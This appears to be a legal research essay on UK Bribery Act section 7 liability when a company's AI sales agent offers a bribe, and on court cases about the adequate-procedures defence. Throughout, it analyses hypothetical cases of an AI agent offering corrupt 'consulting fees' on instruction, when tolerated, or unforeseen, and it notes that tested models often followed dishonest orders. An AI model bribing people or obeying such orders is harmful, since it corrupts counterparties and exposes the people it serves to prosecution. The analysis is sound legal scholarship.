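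Civil courts can hold the deployer liable in other ways. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The Taskforce need not worry much about AI's lack of legal personality, partly because a claimant can sue the deployer for its own carelessness, but carelessness alone does not make a company guilty under section 7.

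The Law Commission and the Taskforce are not entirely independent of each other. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* records that Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, also belonged to the Taskforce's expert group. Even so, the agreement is broad, since two of the three people who represented Thaler in the Supreme Court also took part in the Taskforce's work, Jacob Turner as a drafter and Ryan Abbott as a member of the expert group.

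The reading that excludes AI agents is clearly the stronger one. Courts also generally resolve real doubt about the scope of a criminal offence in the defendant's favour, which supports the same reading. But modern judges apply this rule only when the ordinary methods of interpretation fail to produce an answer, and here they would probably produce one. The argument from purpose is a serious criticism of the law, but accepting it would require a court to change who can be an associated person, which is a job for Parliament.

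### The employees who run the agent

Excluding the AI agent does not take the exporter outside section 7, because people and companies around the agent may be associated persons themselves.

The sales director is the most obvious associated person. He is an employee, so the law presumes that he performs services for the exporter, whether he sells in person or tells software to do it. The law presumes the same of other employees, such as the engineer who connects the agent to the payment system or the analyst who reads a sample of its emails. They may never speak to a customer, but section 8 does not require an associated person to work in sales. A freelance contractor who writes the agent's instructions also performs services for the exporter, but the prosecution would have to prove this without the presumption.

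Being an associated person is not itself a crime, and the engineer who set the £5,000 spending limit with no thought of bribery has not committed one. In the instructed and tolerated cases, though, the prosecution can identify the sales director as the associated person, so it does not need to argue that the software was one.

Lawyers already take this approach to the offence of failing to prevent fraud, which defines an associated person in very similar terms. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical listed company whose AI system drafts an announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows that nobody has signed the contract yet but approves the announcement anyway, expecting to blame the system if anyone complains.

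The law firm WilmerHale treats the finance director as the person whose dishonesty matters, and considers it "largely irrelevant" that the error began in the AI system. The analysis is convincing, but it depends on a human having read and approved the text, whereas the exporter's agent sends its own emails. If nobody read the £4,000 offer before it went out, the prosecution has to look at those who configured or supervised the agent, and it may find that none of them did anything criminal.

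### The distributor that runs the agent

In the outsourced case, the exporter pays another firm to find customers, and that firm's AI agent offers the bribe. The firm is usually a company, and so a legal person, and it performs a service for the exporter by finding customers, whether it uses telephone staff or software. The exporter has no better argument that the firm is not associated with it than if a human employee of the firm had written the email.

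People who work at the firm may also be associated persons of the exporter. Section 8 does not mention a contract between the associated person and the commercial organisation, so an account manager who spends her week running the agent on the exporter's behalf arguably performs services for the exporter as well as for her employer, though a colleague who works only for other clients does not. This could matter because a crime by the account manager may be easier to prove than one by the firm.

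The answer is less certain for a distributor that buys the exporter's products and resells them at its own risk, because it may be doing business purely for itself. But many distributors also promote the exporter's brand, prepare its bids for public contracts or look after its customers, and these can all be services for the exporter. A court would look at the whole arrangement under section 8(4), and a clause stating that the distributor is "not an agent" would not settle the matter.

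The firm could face its own section 7 charge. If its account manager arranged the bribe to win the contract for the exporter and the commission on it for the firm, she meant to obtain business or an advantage for both companies.

### The vendor

A vendor that sells software to the exporter is in a different position from a firm that sells the exporter's products. Under the government's guidance on the Act, a supplier may be an associated person if it can properly be said to perform services for the company rather than simply selling goods.

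Suppose first that the exporter buys a licence, installs the agent on its own computers and runs it with its own staff. The vendor would probably not be an associated person, because it has supplied a product and is not selling anything for the exporter, even if the exporter uses that product to sell. Similarly, a car maker does not perform services for a company whose salesmen drive its cars.

A vendor does not necessarily perform a service by selling software, though a prosecutor might argue that it does because software is not "goods". Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that pure software is unlikely to count as goods under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability for defective products. But that Act serves a different purpose. Under section 8, which does not use the word "goods", the vendor's status depends on what it does for the exporter.

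Many vendors host the agent on their own servers, update it and fix faults, while the customer sets the agent's goals. Hosting and maintenance are services in the ordinary sense, and section 8 does not say that the services must involve sales. On a literal reading, such a vendor is an associated person. This has limited consequences, because someone would still have to commit bribery intending to win business or a business advantage for the customer. A vendor's salesman who bribes the customer's IT manager to renew the subscription is trying to win business for the vendor, not the customer.

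A vendor that sells results is the closest case to a human sales representative. It chooses the prospects, runs the agent, adjusts its tactics and takes a percentage of each contract. In substance, the vendor is finding customers for the exporter, even though the parties may call their agreement a software licence, so it should count as an associated person for the same reason as the firm in the outsourced case.

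The company that developed the underlying AI model usually has a less direct connection to the exporter. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which separate businesses train a general model, adapt it to a particular task, build software around it and monitor it in use. A developer that supplies its model to the vendor, and may never have heard of the exporter, is unlikely to be performing services for the exporter. But one business can do several of these jobs. If the model developer also runs the sales agent for the exporter, that work makes it an associated person.

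Vendors with a stake in the results deserve the closest attention. An engineer at such a vendor might notice that the agent closes more deals when it offers buyers "consulting fees", and adjust it to offer them more often. The exporter could then have an associated person involved in bribery whom none of its staff had met.

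## Who commits the bribery when an AI agent makes the offer?

The exporter's sales director can be an associated person, and so can an outside firm that runs an AI agent for the exporter. Either can make the exporter liable, but only by committing bribery. A human salesman who writes a corrupt offer usually wants to corrupt the buyer, but when software writes the email, the prosecution has to find someone responsible for it who had a guilty mind.

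### "Is, or would be, guilty"

Under section 7(3) of the *Bribery Act 2010*, the associated person, A, bribes someone "if, and only if" A meets one of two conditions. Under paragraph (a), A "is, or would be, guilty" of one of the two bribery offences, whether or not A has been prosecuted. Under paragraph (b), A would be guilty but for two provisions in section 12, which limit the offences to people and companies with a close connection to the UK, such as British citizens, when all the conduct takes place abroad.

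The exporter's AI agent offered a buyer £4,000 to win a contract, and a human who did the same would normally be guilty. A prosecutor might therefore rely on the words "would be" to argue that the agent would be guilty if it were a person.

The wording of section 7 counts against using "would be" to treat software as a person. Section 7(1) introduces A as "a person", so the "would be" test in section 7(3)(a) does not apply to software that is not a person. When Parliament wanted courts to disregard a barrier to guilt, it named the provisions to ignore, as it did in section 7(3)(b). Paragraph (b) would be unnecessary if "would be" in paragraph (a) let a court ignore any barrier to A's conviction. The explanatory notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* give both paragraphs a narrow meaning. The prosecution must show that the person would be guilty "were that person prosecuted under this Act", and paragraph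 (b) only removes the need for a UK connection.

The prosecutor's reading would also convict companies over payments by people whom the law excuses. Suppose a foreign official's guard threatens to shoot a salesman unless he pays. The salesman would probably have the defence of duress, so he would not be guilty of bribery and his employer would not be guilty under section 7. But he "would be guilty" if nobody had threatened him, so a court that allowed that sort of supposition would convict the company.

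Even if a court treated the software as a person, it would still have to decide what that person was thinking. A human who sent the agent's email might have meant to corrupt the buyer, or might have honestly expected her to do some consulting. The Law Commission takes the same approach to mental elements generally, asking what the relevant person knew rather than what the AI system knew.

The words "would be" therefore cover a briber who has died, fled or never faced a charge, but there must still have been a briber.

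### Why recklessness is not enough

The prosecution can prove the section 1 offence by an intention route or a knowledge route. On the intention route, someone must have meant the £4,000 to induce or reward an improper choice by the purchasing manager. On the knowledge route, someone must have made the offer knowing or believing that her accepting the money would itself be improper. Section 6, which applies if she is a foreign official, has only an intention route.

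Neither section mentions recklessness, which means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. The Law Commission gives section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 as an example of an offence that does. It covers false statements that someone makes "knowingly or recklessly" to draw another person into certain financial agreements. A sales director who thinks his new AI agent might bribe somebody one day, and switches it on anyway, is probably reckless, but he has not committed bribery.

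Lawmakers had considered a wider test, under which a payer would have been at fault if he foresaw "a serious risk" that the advantage would be the main reason for the recipient's improper act (summarised in Reed Smith, 2008). The 2010 Act contains nothing similar. Even the wider test would have helped only a little with AI agents, because it concerned a person who makes a payment while unsure of its effect, whereas the reckless sales director is unsure whether there will be a payment at all.

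The word "believes" makes the knowledge route slightly wider than "knows" alone would. But in other areas, such as handling stolen goods, courts have held that suspicion does not amount to belief. A manager who finds a "consulting fee" a bit odd may only suspect that it is a bribe.

### The instructed case

Suppose a sales director tells an AI agent, "Offer her £4,000 if we get the contract, and call it a consulting fee." He has the intention section 1 requires. The only doubt is whether he made the offer, since the agent wrote and sent the email.

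The doctrine of innocent agency addresses a similar problem with human go-betweens. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains that someone who uses an innocent agent commits the offence as a principal, not as an accessory. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the child who gave the dose was innocent.

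The sales director is responsible for the offer whether the AI agent is an innocent agent or a tool. A defence lawyer could argue that it is not an innocent agent, because innocent agents have been people. It would then be a tool, and a man who sends a corrupt offer through a mail-merge program has made the offer himself. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, which sets out prosecutors' understanding of the law, describes a principal as someone who "performs or causes" the criminal act with the required state of mind, and the sales director caused it. Section 1(5) makes the distinction even less important, because a person can offer a bribe directly or through a third party, and the offer is direct if the AI agent is not a third party.

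Academic writing on AI and crime treats this situation as straightforward. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, Giannini and Kwik (2023) compare how three countries approach criminal liability for AI. They set aside cases in which a human deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. They accept that prosecutors may struggle to prove intention in these cases, but see no gap in the law itself.

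The case could be a little harder if the agent fills in the details. Suppose the sales director writes "find out what she wants for herself and make sure she gets it", and the agent settles on the £4,000. The Law Commission notes that a defendant might call an AI system's unpredicted output an "intervening cause", an event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the result. That would be a poor argument here, because the agent did what the director asked and he left it only the amount to choose.

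The sales director might also make the order conditional: "If the discount doesn't work, offer her something personally." The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of bank robbers who hope not to use their guns but intend to fire if they meet resistance. They still intend the violence, and a sales director who would rather win with a discount can intend a bribe in the same way.

If, however, he told the agent only to invite the manager to an ordinary business lunch, and it added the offer of a £4,000 fee, he neither intended nor foresaw that offer. Asking the agent to arrange a lunch with the same customer does not make him responsible for it.

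An agent might also refuse the corrupt order, though the models that Köbis and colleagues tested usually complied with dishonest ones. If it refuses, there is no offer. The sales director may be guilty of attempted bribery, but that is an offence under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, and section 7(3) refers only to sections 1 and 6 of the Bribery Act. The exporter would probably avoid liability under section 7 because the software it happened to buy refused the order.

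### The tolerated case

The sales director knew about the agent's earlier "fees" and left it running, but he never typed an instruction to offer a bribe. The prosecution must therefore use other evidence to prove his intention or knowledge, and must also show that he did something that counts as offering a bribe.

The best argument that he had the necessary intention is that he wanted the bribes to be offered. If he left the agent alone because the fees were winning contracts, his purpose was for buyers to receive offers and be swayed by them. A jury can infer this from his behaviour, and section 1 does not require a written instruction.

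The sales director may reply that he liked the agent for its speed and its good emails, and regarded the fees as an unfortunate side effect. The prosecution could cite *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a man killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's act and he realised this. That was a murder case, and the director could argue that "intends" in section 1 means aim or purpose. But if a court applied the same test, the outcome would depend largely on how often the agent offers money.

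Suppose the agent offers a bribe in 19 out of 20 close negotiations. The sales director can then be almost sure that it will offer one in the next close negotiation. If it offers a bribe in only one out of 20, the next negotiation will probably not include one, but the chance of at least one bribe in 100 such negotiations is over 99%, assuming they are independent. He is then virtually certain that the agent will bribe someone, but not that it will bribe this purchasing manager. A prosecution concerns a particular bribe, and it is not clear that foreseeing some bribe would be enough.

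The closest authority is a case about accomplices, *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), which the Crown Prosecution Service cites. Maxwell guided a car to the scene of a terrorist attack without knowing what form the attack would take. He was guilty because the crime was within the range of offences he had intended to help with, so a defendant need not know every detail. But Maxwell knew that the men in the car were on their way to commit a crime, whereas the sales director with the one-in-20 agent does not know that any single negotiation will involve one.

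#### Refusing to look

A different sales director reads one email that mentions a "consulting fee", guesses what it means, and asks the IT department to stop copying him in. Courts call this wilful blindness. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), the House of Lords accepted that a court may infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or did not ask because he did not want his suspicions confirmed.

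Wilful blindness fits the knowledge route of section 1 better than the intention route, because it can help to prove that a manager knew the fees were improper but is weaker evidence of what he intended. It also requires a deliberate choice not to find out. A busy manager who never opened the agent's reports may only have been careless, which is not enough to prove knowledge.

#### Doing nothing

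The prosecution still has to show that the sales director "offers, promises or gives" something. This is easier if he acted after he learned of the fees, because he then knew what would follow. For example, he may have raised the agent's budget, assigned it a new customer or told it to "keep doing what works".

If he merely left the agent running, the prosecution has a problem, because English criminal law seldom punishes inaction. Two cases could help the prosecution. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court treated leaving the car there as part of one continuing act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter woke to find that his cigarette had set fire to his mattress, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about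 it.

A prosecutor could argue that running an AI agent is a continuing act, or that whoever starts one must stop it when it goes wrong. Either argument would stretch the meaning of "offers", which describes something more specific than causing harm. Both would probably work best against a sales director who controls the agent day to day, and less well against an analyst who reads a sample of the emails and keeps quiet, because the analyst neither started the agent nor directed it.

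#### Why he is not an accessory

To convict the sales director of assisting or encouraging bribery because he stood by while it happened, the prosecution must prove that the main offender, or principal, committed an offence, according to vLex. An AI agent cannot commit an offence, so if the software made the offer without any human's order, the sales director is either the principal or not guilty.

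The position is different if another human is guilty. Suppose a regional manager ordered the bribe, and the sales director, who could have overruled him, read the order and let it stand. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that staying at the scene of a crime without objecting, despite having the power to object, may be evidence of encouragement. The prosecution would have to prove that the director intended to encourage the manager. Since *R v Jogee* (2016), foresight that someone else will commit a crime has counted only as evidence of that intention.

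Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 contains offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which a person can commit even if the crime never takes place. These offences cannot make the exporter liable under section 7, because they are not offences under section 1 or 6. The rule on senior officers who connive at bribery does not make the exporter liable either, because it applies only if the company has itself committed bribery.

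### The unforeseen case

Nobody told the exporter's AI agent to bribe anyone, and nobody knew or suspected that it would. The sales director set the target to win contracts, and the engineer allowed payments of up to £5,000 to save time on approvals. Neither intended a bribe, so neither is guilty under section 1 or 6. Because no associated person is guilty of either offence, the exporter has not committed the section 7 offence.

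The prosecution cannot prove bribery by combining what several innocent people knew. One employee may know that the agent pays "consultants", and another may know that the name on the latest payment belongs to a customer's purchasing manager. Together they know enough to reveal the bribe. But section 7(3) requires A to be guilty, so at least one person or company must have committed the whole offence or been an accessory to it.

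The agent's own records do not supply the missing state of mind either. An AI agent may write out its reasoning before it acts, and the exporter's agent might have written that a private payment would persuade the manager to ignore the rival's lower price. That note would be close to a confession if a salesman had written it, but when software writes it, it shows only how the offer came about, because the state of mind of something that is not a person does not count.

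Carelessness would be hard to prove even if the law punished it. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which the usual ingredients of negligence (awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking) do not identify any particular human as responsible. Many people may have contributed to what an AI system does, and they may be unable to predict or control it. The article is mainly about automated vehicles, and the law already punishes careless driving. There is no offence of careless bribery, so a prosecution based on carelessness would fail before this problem of proof arose.

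The exporter then never has to show that it had adequate procedures, because the defence matters only once the prosecution has proved a bribe by an associated person. Oddly, a company that gave its agent a sales target, a payment account and no rules would be in the same position as one that had tested the agent for months.

The purchasing manager might still be guilty under section 2, which applies to a person who accepts an advantage intending to perform her job improperly in return. It does not require anyone to be guilty of bribing her, so she could go to prison even if the exporter and all its staff are innocent of bribery.

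### Finding out before the money goes out

Someone at the company may learn of an unforeseen offer before the bribe is paid. For example, a finance manager at the exporter might see the £4,000 in a list of pending payments, read the agent's emails and understand what the money is for. She had nothing to do with the offer, which has already been made. But section 1 covers a person who "offers, promises or gives", so making the payment can be a separate act of bribery.

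If the finance manager approves the payment, she gives the advantage. If she intends to reward the purchasing manager for improperly choosing the exporter, that satisfies the intention route. If she only wants to avoid an awkward dispute with a new customer, the knowledge route still covers her, because she knows that the purchasing manager should not accept the money and that route does not require a wish to corrupt. The prosecution must also prove that she meant to obtain or keep business, or a business advantage, for the exporter. Paying to keep the contract would be enough.

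Section 6 is less suitable if the recipient is a foreign official who has already awarded the contract. It requires an intention to influence the official and, unlike section 1, does not mention rewards. The prosecution could argue that the payment was meant to secure future favours, or could charge under section 1, which also covers public functions performed abroad.

If the payment system will send the money automatically and the finance manager fails to stop it, the prosecution again has to show that her inaction counts as an act. She is in a weaker position if her job includes stopping improper payments, but even then it is not obvious that she "gives" the money. If she learns of the bribe only after the purchasing manager has been paid, she does not commit bribery by keeping quiet. Disguising the payment in the accounts could be a different crime, such as false accounting, but that would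 not trigger section 7.

### The outsourced case

The outside firm that runs the agent can be guilty of bribery only if a human's guilty mind can be attributed to it.

Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) raises this point about the offence of failing to prevent fraud. When the associated person is a company, the prosecution may need to attribute the relevant acts to it by showing that one of its senior managers committed them. The same reasoning applies to bribery. If the firm's managing director told the agent to pay the purchasing manager, the firm is guilty under section 1, and the exporter is liable under section 7 unless it had adequate procedures.

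If a junior account manager gave the order, the firm may not be guilty of bribery even though she is. The prosecution would then do better to treat her as the exporter's associated person in her own right, which is possible if she performs services for the exporter. But a court might find that she worked only for the firm, in which case the exporter would have no associated person who is guilty of bribery.

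The firm might have committed its own section 7 offence by failing to prevent the account manager's bribe, but prosecutors could not rely on that offence in a section 7 case against the exporter, because section 7(3) requires an underlying offence under section 1 or 6.

It does not matter if the firm is foreign and has no close connection to the UK, because the court must disregard the lack of a connection under section 7(3)(b).

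If nobody at the firm knew about the offer, the same gap arises as in the unforeseen case, but at the firm instead of the exporter. The exporter's staff could still be guilty. Suppose the sales director has learned that the firm's agent bribes buyers, and he sends the firm a list of difficult customers for that reason. He would be using the firm, whose staff suspect nothing, much as the mother in *Michael* used the nurse and the child.

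### Prompts and logs as evidence

An AI agent could send the same email offering £4,000 because someone told it to, because someone tolerated such offers, or without anyone foreseeing it, so a prosecution would depend heavily on the records around the email. People have always been able to order a bribe in a private conversation, but a sales director who wants software to pay one usually has to type something, which can leave a record.

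WilmerHale, writing about fraud, expects investigators to ask for the instructions a suspect gave an AI tool and to look for "outcome-oriented" prompts that were likely to produce misleading text. In a bribery case, an instruction to pay the purchasing manager would be close to conclusive evidence of intent. "Do whatever it takes to close this deal" is far less clear. A jury might read it as a hint, but managers often say such things to human staff without meaning bribery.

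Changes to the agent's instructions may be more revealing than the instructions themselves. If the original prompt prohibited payments to customers' employees, and the sales director deleted that line a week after sales fell, the deletion would suggest that he was willing to let the agent pay bribes. Access logs could show that he opened the emails about earlier "fees", or muted an alert about them. The records can also help him, since an unaltered prohibition, or a message asking the vendor why the agent had paid a consultant, suggests that he did not want bribes.

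However, a log of him opening an email does not show that he read or understood it. An AI agent may send hundreds of messages a day, and a summary that mentions "incentives for key contacts" could refer to an ordinary discount. The agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence. The Law Commission points out that even technical experts find it difficult to know why modern AI systems produce the outputs they do.

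The Commission's example of an AI system that sends investors false statements, with no human checking them, shows how much such evidence might prove. The prosecution would have to prove that the company knew of a false statement, or was reckless about whether the statements were true. The Commission thinks knowledge may be difficult to prove, because the company knew that the system was sending statements but not that it had sent any particular one. Recklessness may be difficult to prove too, since the company might not have foreseen the risk, or might reasonably have thought it very small. That would depend on how the company had developed, trained and deployed the system.

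The prosecution cannot prove bribery by showing recklessness. Test results, complaints and internal warnings could all show that the exporter's managers knew their agent might misbehave, and this evidence could prove recklessness in the case of the investor statements. In a bribery trial, it would matter only if it helped to show that someone intended the bribe or knew what was going on.

Lawyers should be cautious about applying arguments from fraud to bribery. WilmerHale argues that training in the limits of AI could count against a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement without checking it, because fraud by false representation covers a person who knows that a statement "might be" untrue. Section 1 of the Bribery Act has no equivalent wording. A sales director who has learned on a course that his AI agent might offer a bribe does not necessarily intend it to do so.

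An exporter that wants a quick settlement might accept that its sales director "must have known", even if it is unclear from the logs whether the director did.

### Bribes offered to an AI agent

The customer might also replace its purchasing manager with an AI agent. Section 7 would not make the customer liable if its agent took a bribe, because the offence covers paying bribes, not receiving them. But the supplier's position is uncertain.

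Suppose one of the exporter's human salesmen writes to the customer's AI purchasing agent: "Choose us and I'll send £4,000 to any account you like." He has a corrupt purpose and is clearly an associated person of the exporter. But section 1 requires him to offer the advantage "to another person", and the purchasing agent is not a person. The prosecution could argue that an offer to the customer's software is an offer to the customer, which is a person because it is a company, but £4,000 paid to the customer itself looks like a discount.

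The account might instead belong to a human, such as the IT manager who maintains the purchasing agent. The advantage would then reach another person, and under section 1(4) the person who receives it need not be the one who acts improperly. But the intention route still requires the salesman to intend "a person" to act improperly. Paying the IT manager to adjust the software in the exporter's favour would be an ordinary bribe. If the IT manager does nothing and the software makes the choice alone, however, it is hard to identify a person whom the salesman intended to act improperly. The knowledge route might still apply if it would be improper for the IT manager merely to accept the money.

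Section 6 is even more clearly about humans, because it defines a foreign public official as "an individual", so a ministry's AI system for scoring tenders is not an official. An offer to that system could fall within section 6 only if the money was for an official, or for someone else at the official's request or with their agreement.

A salesman who believes he is writing to a human purchasing manager, when software is answering her emails, may be guilty of attempted bribery even if the full offence was impossible. An attempt probably would not make the exporter liable under section 7, as with the agent that refuses a corrupt order.

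Parliament had already dealt with a similar problem in fraud law. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had thought it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, but considered an express provision unnecessary. Parliament included one anyway, in terms general enough to cover software.

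The Bribery Act, passed four years later, has no equivalent of section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006. As the law stands, a salesman who lies to the customer's AI purchasing agent about the quality of his goods can be guilty of fraud, but he may not be guilty of bribery if he offers it £4,000. A court should not read too much into the omission, because the two Acts deal with different wrongs and there is no sign that anyone thought about bribing machines in 2010. Still, it would be harder to argue that "another person" includes software when Parliament had recently used express words to cover machines. Even a provision matching section 2(5) would not cover an offer that the exporter's AI agent made and no human intended, because section 2(5) applies to lies told to machines and still requires a person to tell the lie dishonestly.

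## How has the adequate-procedures defence been judged so far?

If the exporter's sales director told the AI agent to offer the £4,000, the prosecution can prove a bribe by an associated person, and the exporter needs the adequate-procedures defence. No appeal court appears to have ruled on what "adequate" means. Only one jury is known to have considered the defence, and it convicted the company. Most of the other evidence on what counts as adequate comes from official guidance and from companies that settled and so never argued the defence.

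### What the company must prove

Section 7(2) of the *Bribery Act 2010* puts the burden of proof on the company, so jurors who think the procedures are as likely to have been inadequate as adequate should convict.

The procedures must have been in place when the bribe occurred. If a company discovers a bribe and then rewrites its rules, the prosecutor or the judge may treat it more leniently, but the new rules do not give it a defence.

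A single bribe does not by itself show that a company's procedures were inadequate. According to the Ministry of Justice's official guidance of March 2011, *The Bribery Act 2010*, the Act is not aimed at well-run companies that experience "an isolated incident".

In *The Corporate 'Failure to Prevent' Principle in the UK Bribery Act 2010*, Korotana (2024) also argues that section 7 is meant to discourage an institutional culture of bribery. But section 7(2) refers to procedures rather than culture, so a company can still lose if it did little to stop one dishonest person, even if everyone else there is honest.

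### The six principles

The six principles in the Ministry's guidance ask the following of a company:

- Proportionate procedures: a company's measures should match its bribery risks and the nature, scale and complexity of its business. They should be clear and practical, and the company should enforce them.
- Top-level commitment: the directors or owners should be committed to preventing bribery, and should foster a culture in which it is never acceptable.
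- Risk assessment: the company should periodically assess the risks of bribery on its behalf, inside and outside the business, and keep a record.
- Due diligence: the company should check the people who perform services for it, or will do so, with more care where the risk is greater.
- Communication, including training: people throughout the company should understand its anti-bribery rules.
- Monitoring and review: the company should keep checking its procedures and improve them where necessary.

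The procedures a company needs depend on its size and the risk of bribery. The Ministry of Justice suggests that a very small business may be able to explain its policies in occasional oral briefings, while a large one may need extensive written material. A company needs no procedures for an associated person if it has properly concluded that the person poses no risk, but it needs much more extensive procedures for an agent who negotiates with foreign officials on its behalf.

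The Ministry also expects a court to focus on the procedures meant to stop the particular person who bribed. If the sales director ordered the bribe and the exporter never checked what he did, its thorough vetting of overseas consultants will be of little help.

The Act does not require courts to follow the guidance. The Ministry describes it as "not prescriptive" and adds that departing from it does not create a presumption of inadequate procedures. The Act also does not guarantee a defence to a company that follows all six principles.

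Chambers lists the guidance as updated on 22 January 2025, but officials changed only the descriptive text on the government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* page, according to its update log. That text has no reference to AI, and the guidance itself dates from 2011.

### R v Skansen Interiors

The only contested case involved modest sums and a small company, Skansen Interiors, which fitted out offices and had about 30 staff. Mondaq's *Failing to prevent bribery* describes it as a localised business that worked in a handful of cities from an open-plan office. In 2013 it won two refurbishment contracts, worth £6 million in total, from the property firm DTZ. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *R v Skansen Interiors Limited*, it later emerged that Skansen's managing director, Stephen Banks, had bribed a DTZ project manager, Graham Deakin.

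Skansen made two payments totalling £10,000. According to Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures under Bribery Act*, the money went to a separate company that had done no work for Skansen, and Skansen's management board approved the invoices. Deakin was to receive another £29,000.

A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious and stopped the £29,000 payment. He began an internal investigation, introduced an anti-bribery policy, dismissed Banks and reported the matter to the authorities, according to Travers Smith's *Bribery Update*. Banks pleaded guilty to bribery. The Crown Prosecution Service also charged Skansen under section 7. JD Supra's *UK jury verdict clarifies adequate* notes that this caused some surprise, because the company had reported itself and was by then dormant.

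Skansen had no specific Bribery Act policy in 2013. It argued that a small local firm did not need one, since everybody knew that bribery was forbidden, according to Hogan Lovells' *Delusions of adequacy*. CMS's *The jury is out on compliance* lists other points the company relied on. It had controls on invoice payments, and its contracts with DTZ prohibited bribery and allowed termination if it occurred. Emails showed that Banks knew he had to avoid bribery. The company had also stopped the largest payment, which it presented as proof that its procedures worked.

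The prosecution answered each of these points. The invoice controls had let through two payments for work that nobody had done. A clause in a customer's contract prohibits bribery by the contractor but does nothing to detect it. Banks's knowledge made his conduct worse but did not show that anyone was checking on him. Skansen's best point was the £29,000 payment it had stopped, but this depended on a new chief executive who doubted the arrangement, and someone else in the job might have paid. His new policy came too late because the bribery had taken place the year before.

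After a two-day trial at Southwark Crown Court, the jury found Skansen guilty on 21 February 2018. The company had no assets to pay a fine, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, a conviction without a punishment.

The case has almost no value as a precedent, although lawyers have drawn many lessons from it. A jury does not give reasons, so nobody knows whether the missing policy, the approved invoices or something else decided the verdict. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* points out that no judgment explains what adequate procedures are. It bases its conclusion that companies face a "high bar" partly on later comments by Camilla de Silva, then a senior official at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). Her comments are not a ruling on the law, though they are useful to a company that wants to avoid prosecution.

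Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case is a precedent for anything and reject the popular conclusion that its lesson is to have robust policies. They have a point because the facts were unusual. The briber ran the company, so prosecutors could probably have treated him as its directing mind and charged the company with bribery itself. Parliament created section 7 mainly for bribes paid by people much further from a company's leadership. The case is still a warning to small firms that a jury may not accept common sense as a substitute for procedures.

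### Standard Bank

Companies that settle through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) accept that their procedures fell short, and the published statement of facts usually explains how. Sir Brian Leveson approved the UK's first DPA in November 2015, for a section 7 offence by London-based Standard Bank.

Standard Bank and a sister company, Stanbic Bank Tanzania, were helping the Tanzanian government to borrow $600 million. They had proposed a fee of 1.4% of the sum raised. The fee then rose to 2.4%, and the extra $6 million went to a local company called EGMA. The head of the Tanzanian tax authority was EGMA's chairman and one of its shareholders. There was no evidence that EGMA had done anything for the money, and most of it was withdrawn in cash within days.

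The SFO alleged that Stanbic and two of its executives had paid EGMA to win the government's favour, but not that anyone at Standard Bank knew of a bribe. Standard Bank's failure was leaving the checks on EGMA to Stanbic. Its anti-bribery policy was unclear about who should investigate a third party when two companies in the group worked on the same deal, and it had not trained its staff well enough to make up for this. A large fee for a little-known company chaired by a government official should have led someone in London to ask questions.

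The bank agreed to pay $25.2 million in surrendered profits and penalties, plus about $7 million in compensation to Tanzania. An exporter that hires another firm to find customers could make the same mistake if it assumes the firm is supervising its own AI agent.

### Ultra Electronics

The more recent case of Ultra Electronics, a British defence and aerospace supplier, involved a greater variety of failures. Mr Justice Hilliard approved its DPA on 1 May 2026. Mondaq's *Ultra Electronics DPA* explains that the agreement covered three section 7 offences, over one contract in Oman and two that the company sought in Algeria.

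The bribes resembled the exporter's "consulting fee". In Oman, a local company received about £1.3 million for consultancy services connected to an airports project, and prosecutors alleged that the money was used to pay an official. In Algeria, employees and agents arranged consultancy agreements and commissions meant for senior officials. Some of these fees depended on Ultra winning the contract and were never paid because it lost.

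Ultra had anti-bribery policies but no formal process for assessing bribery risks. Its rules on joint ventures were generic and allowed little oversight of its own employees. Staff were supposed to fill in forms and get authorisation before submitting a bid, but they could easily ignore or bypass these controls. The company also wrongly rated some countries as low-risk, so its agents in Algeria did not receive the more extensive checks they should have had.

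Ultra agreed to pay a penalty of about £10 million and £4.8 million in costs. It had made no money from the bribes. It reported a £31.8 million loss on the Omani project and did not win the Algerian contracts. The expected profit on the Algerian contracts was £1.4 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*.

The sentencing guideline allows a court to treat "some effort" at prevention as a sign of lesser culpability. In Ultra's case this was not enough to reduce the overall level of culpability, because the bribery involved national officials and had gone on for a long time. Ultra received a 45% discount for reporting itself and co-operating, but not the full 50%, because it had disclosed the Omani conduct late.

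### How much the settlements prove

Standard Bank and Ultra fit a pattern that A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* finds in all the SFO's section 7 convictions and DPAs: the company had some procedures, but people sidestepped them or nobody enforced them. CMS (2023) adds that even substantial and sophisticated controls have counted as inadequate where gaps in them allowed the bribery.

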